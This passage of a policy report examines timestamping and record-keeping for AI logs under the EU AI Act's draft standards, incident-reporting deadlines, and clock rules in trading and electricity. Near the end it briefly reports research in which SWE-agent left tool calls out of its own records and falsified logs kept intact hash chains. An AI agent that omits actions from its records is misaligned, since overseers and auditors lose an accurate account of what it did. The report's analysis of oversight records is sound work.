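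### What the draft standards add

Standards bodies are drafting two standards that would set out Article 12's requirements in more detail. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final-draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was open for comments. European publication is planned for 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

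ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November 2025 draft of the international standard, recommends ("should") that log entries have timestamps. If an entry has a timestamp, the draft requires ("shall") that it record the time of the event, with an accuracy and precision appropriate to the type of event and the system's purpose. This rule gives no figure in seconds or milliseconds. The draft also recommends that entries follow the order of the events where technically feasible.

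The requirement to record the time of the event rules out timestamping all entries at the end of a run, even with a perfect clock.

The provider decides what accuracy is appropriate but must explain and justify the choice in its technical documentation. A provider could reasonably defend an error of one second for an agent that sends a few emails an hour, but would find it harder to defend for hundreds of agents that respond to one another's messages within seconds. An auditor could use the justification to challenge a poor choice, and could compare the stated accuracy with the machine's synchronisation records.

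Under the draft's general requirements, the organisation must identify what protection its logs need for integrity and confidentiality. The requirements don't specify a hash chain or a time-stamping authority. A provider that expects only outside attacks might therefore protect its logs against hackers but still be able to change them itself.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), requires logs that let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to check that it stayed within its intended purpose. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take longer than six months.

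CEN also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. This could help auditors find omissions, which are hard to see in an ordinary log. If a person must approve every payment within an hour, for example, the system could log "no approval by 15:00" when an approval is missed. A log that records only approvals would have no entry for the missed one. But someone has to anticipate the omission and set up the check.

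### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the amended text of the rule, also sets maximum reporting periods, which start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

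Two US states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The starting point given here for New York is the one the governor's office described when the law was signed in December 2025.

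| Law | Type of incident | What starts the period | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incident | Becoming aware of it | 15 days |
| EU | Death of a person | Becoming aware of the incident | 10 days |
| EU | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of it | 2 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | Discovering it | 15 days |
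| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Determining that it occurred | 72 hours |

None of these deadlines limits how long a company may take to discover an incident. A company with a poor monitor could find a serious incident after eight months, report it the next day, and meet every deadline in the table.

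The EU allows an incomplete first report, so a provider doesn't need an accurate timeline within two days. But the provider must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that might affect later findings about the cause. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot could count as such a change, because it may replace the log with an older version.

Under the 2026 amendment, a company that develops both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is based on generally reports incidents to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office can also order the operators it supervises to retain data and documents, which could preserve logs they would otherwise delete after six months.

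### When did the company know?

Each deadline depends on what a company knew and when, so the date of discovery needs a reliable record too. In this invented case, a company reports an incident on 20 June under a 15-day rule:

| Possible moment of discovery | Deadline | Report on 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June: a monitor raises an alert | 16 June | Late |
| 4 June: an engineer reads the alert | 19 June | Late |
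| 10 June: managers conclude that the incident is serious | 25 June | On time |

The law has to specify which of these moments counts, and the authority still needs to know when it occurred. The moments can be far apart, as they were at OpenAI after its monitoring tool raised an alert in June 2026.

A clock error of a few seconds would almost never change whether a report was on time. The more serious problem is that the company usually keeps the alerts, messages and meeting notes that show what it knew, and it benefits if the discovery seems to have happened later than it did. This is the opposite of the usual motive for backdating, which is to make an event seem earlier.

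If the company gets a signed timestamp from an outside authority for its managers' conclusion on 10 June, the timestamp proves that the document existed by then, but not that nobody at the company knew about the incident on 4 June. Copies of all alerts, sent to an outside party as the monitor raises them, would be better evidence because the company couldn't remove them afterwards. They would still not show when an engineer read an alert.

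The date may also depend on two organisations. Suppose a hospital that uses an AI system becomes aware of an incident on 1 March and tells the provider on 10 March. If the hospital's awareness starts the 15-day period, the provider has until 16 March. Both parties then need a record of when the hospital became aware and when it told the provider.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential that providers track and document relevant information continuously, before any serious incident occurs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains a similar commitment for providers of the riskiest models. Neither expectation makes the records independent of the company.

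### Clock limits in trading and electricity

Stock market regulators need to know whether one trader acted before another, often at a different firm. The EU's current clock rules are in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail collects records of orders and trades from exchanges and brokers, and its rules use the time kept by NIST as the reference for their clocks. The North American grid standard PRC-002 applies to equipment that records faults and switch operations at selected points on the grid.

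The errors of two clocks add up, so the last column is twice each limit:

| Rule | Largest permitted clock error | Gap needed to establish order |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-frequency trading | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| EU, most other automated trading | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| EU, trading by voice | 1 s | 2 s |
| US audit trail, exchanges | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| US audit trail, brokers' electronic orders | 50 ms | 100 ms |
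| US audit trail, manual orders | 1 s | 2 s |
| North American grid recorders | 2 ms | 4 ms |

These limits vary with the speed of the activity. A trader on the telephone can't act within a millisecond, so a more accurate clock would add little. An AI rule with a single limit for every system would not account for these differences in speed. The ISO/IEC draft's "appropriate" accuracy allows for them but gives an auditor no fixed number to enforce.

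The trading rules also require evidence that the clocks meet the limits. US brokers must log each synchronisation and its result, note when a clock drifts beyond the limit, and keep this log for at least five years. EU firms must be able to trace their time to UTC and identify the exact point in their systems where they apply a timestamp. An ordinary agent transcript usually comes with none of this information.

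### The 2003 blackout

The grid limit followed an investigation that had too few comparable timestamps. On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread through parts of the United States and Canada and affected about 50 million people. Much of the final collapse took only minutes, so investigators had to sequence very many closely spaced events to find out which failures had caused others.

The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the blackout, found that many of the timestamps in its records were wrong. Some recorders' clocks had not been set to a national time standard, and some computers had fallen behind during the emergency and stamped events late. The investigators had to compare thousands of data items to work out the sequence of events. In its final report of April 2004, the task force said wider use of synchronised recorders would have made this much faster and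 easier, and recommended that regulators require them.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, adopted PRC-018-1. This standard required the clocks in recording equipment to be within two milliseconds of UTC. The limit later became part of PRC-002.

The blackout is good evidence that poor synchronisation can slow an investigation across many organisations, but weaker evidence that a clock limit alone is enough. Even a computer with a perfect clock can stamp an event late if it has a long queue of events to process, and the same could happen to a harness handling many tool calls at once.

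### Qualified timestamps in EU law

EU law gives special weight to some timestamps from outside authorities. Under Regulation (EU) No 910/2014, known as eIDAS, a *qualified electronic time stamp* must come from a provider that meets EU requirements and is officially supervised. It must use an accurate time source linked to UTC, carry the provider's signature or seal, and be bound to the data in a way that reasonably prevents undetected changes.

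A court must presume that the date and time of a qualified electronic timestamp are accurate and that the data have not changed since, unless the other side proves otherwise. A court can't reject an ordinary electronic timestamp just because it is electronic or not qualified, but whoever relies on it may have to show that it is accurate.

For an agent's transcript, the presumption would be that this version existed at the stated time and that nobody has altered it since. It wouldn't cover whether the transcript is true or complete, or when the harness first wrote it.

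Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require qualified timestamps. Providers can still use them, and they would be most useful when a document's date is in dispute, for example if a provider says it finished a safety evaluation before release.

### Should AI logs have a clock rule?

The main argument for a legal limit on clock error comes from the blackout inquiry, which showed that investigators need comparable times when an incident involves several organisations. The attack on Hugging Face involved at least three companies' systems. Heinzl and Nissl also found no stated bound on clock error in the detectors they surveyed. A legal limit would give auditors a bound to start from, provided that companies also had to prove they met it. Applying this argument to AI logs is an inference from other sectors, not a finding about AI incidents.

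Cost is one objection. The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds complexity and expense and can slow an AI system down, but this applies to logging in general, and accurate time often costs little by comparison. AWS already advertises error bounds well below a millisecond, so a 50 ms limit should be easy to meet there. It would probably be harder for an AI system in a device that often loses its internet connection.

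A second objection concerns privacy. The same draft notes that organisations may have to limit what they log, or how long they keep it, to avoid collecting unnecessary personal data. Precise times could add to this problem, although the draft does not say so. If a log without names shows an action at 14:03:07.412, someone with access to another service's log could match the time and identify the user. This is a stronger reason to restrict access to precise times, or to round them in copies for outsiders, than to let the original clock be wrong.

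A rule could also give false assurance. Dai and colleagues' falsified records had intact hash chains, and a false log can likewise have perfectly synchronised timestamps. An inspector who checked only the clock would approve it. No study discussed here has tested whether inspectors would make this mistake, but the risk seems real if the clock is the easiest thing to check.

The most serious objection is that missing records may matter more than records with inexact times. In Dai and colleagues' tests, SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records, and no clock could have restored them. According to the ISO/IEC draft itself, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

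The July 2026 transcripts support this objection. They gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them, and even an ordinary computer clock would usually have been far more accurate than the estimates. Requiring a timestamp for every action would therefore have helped METR far more than requiring an existing clock to be more accurate. The blackout investigators had plenty of timestamps but could not compare them. A strict limit on clock error would help AI investigators most once their logs also contain plenty of timestamps.
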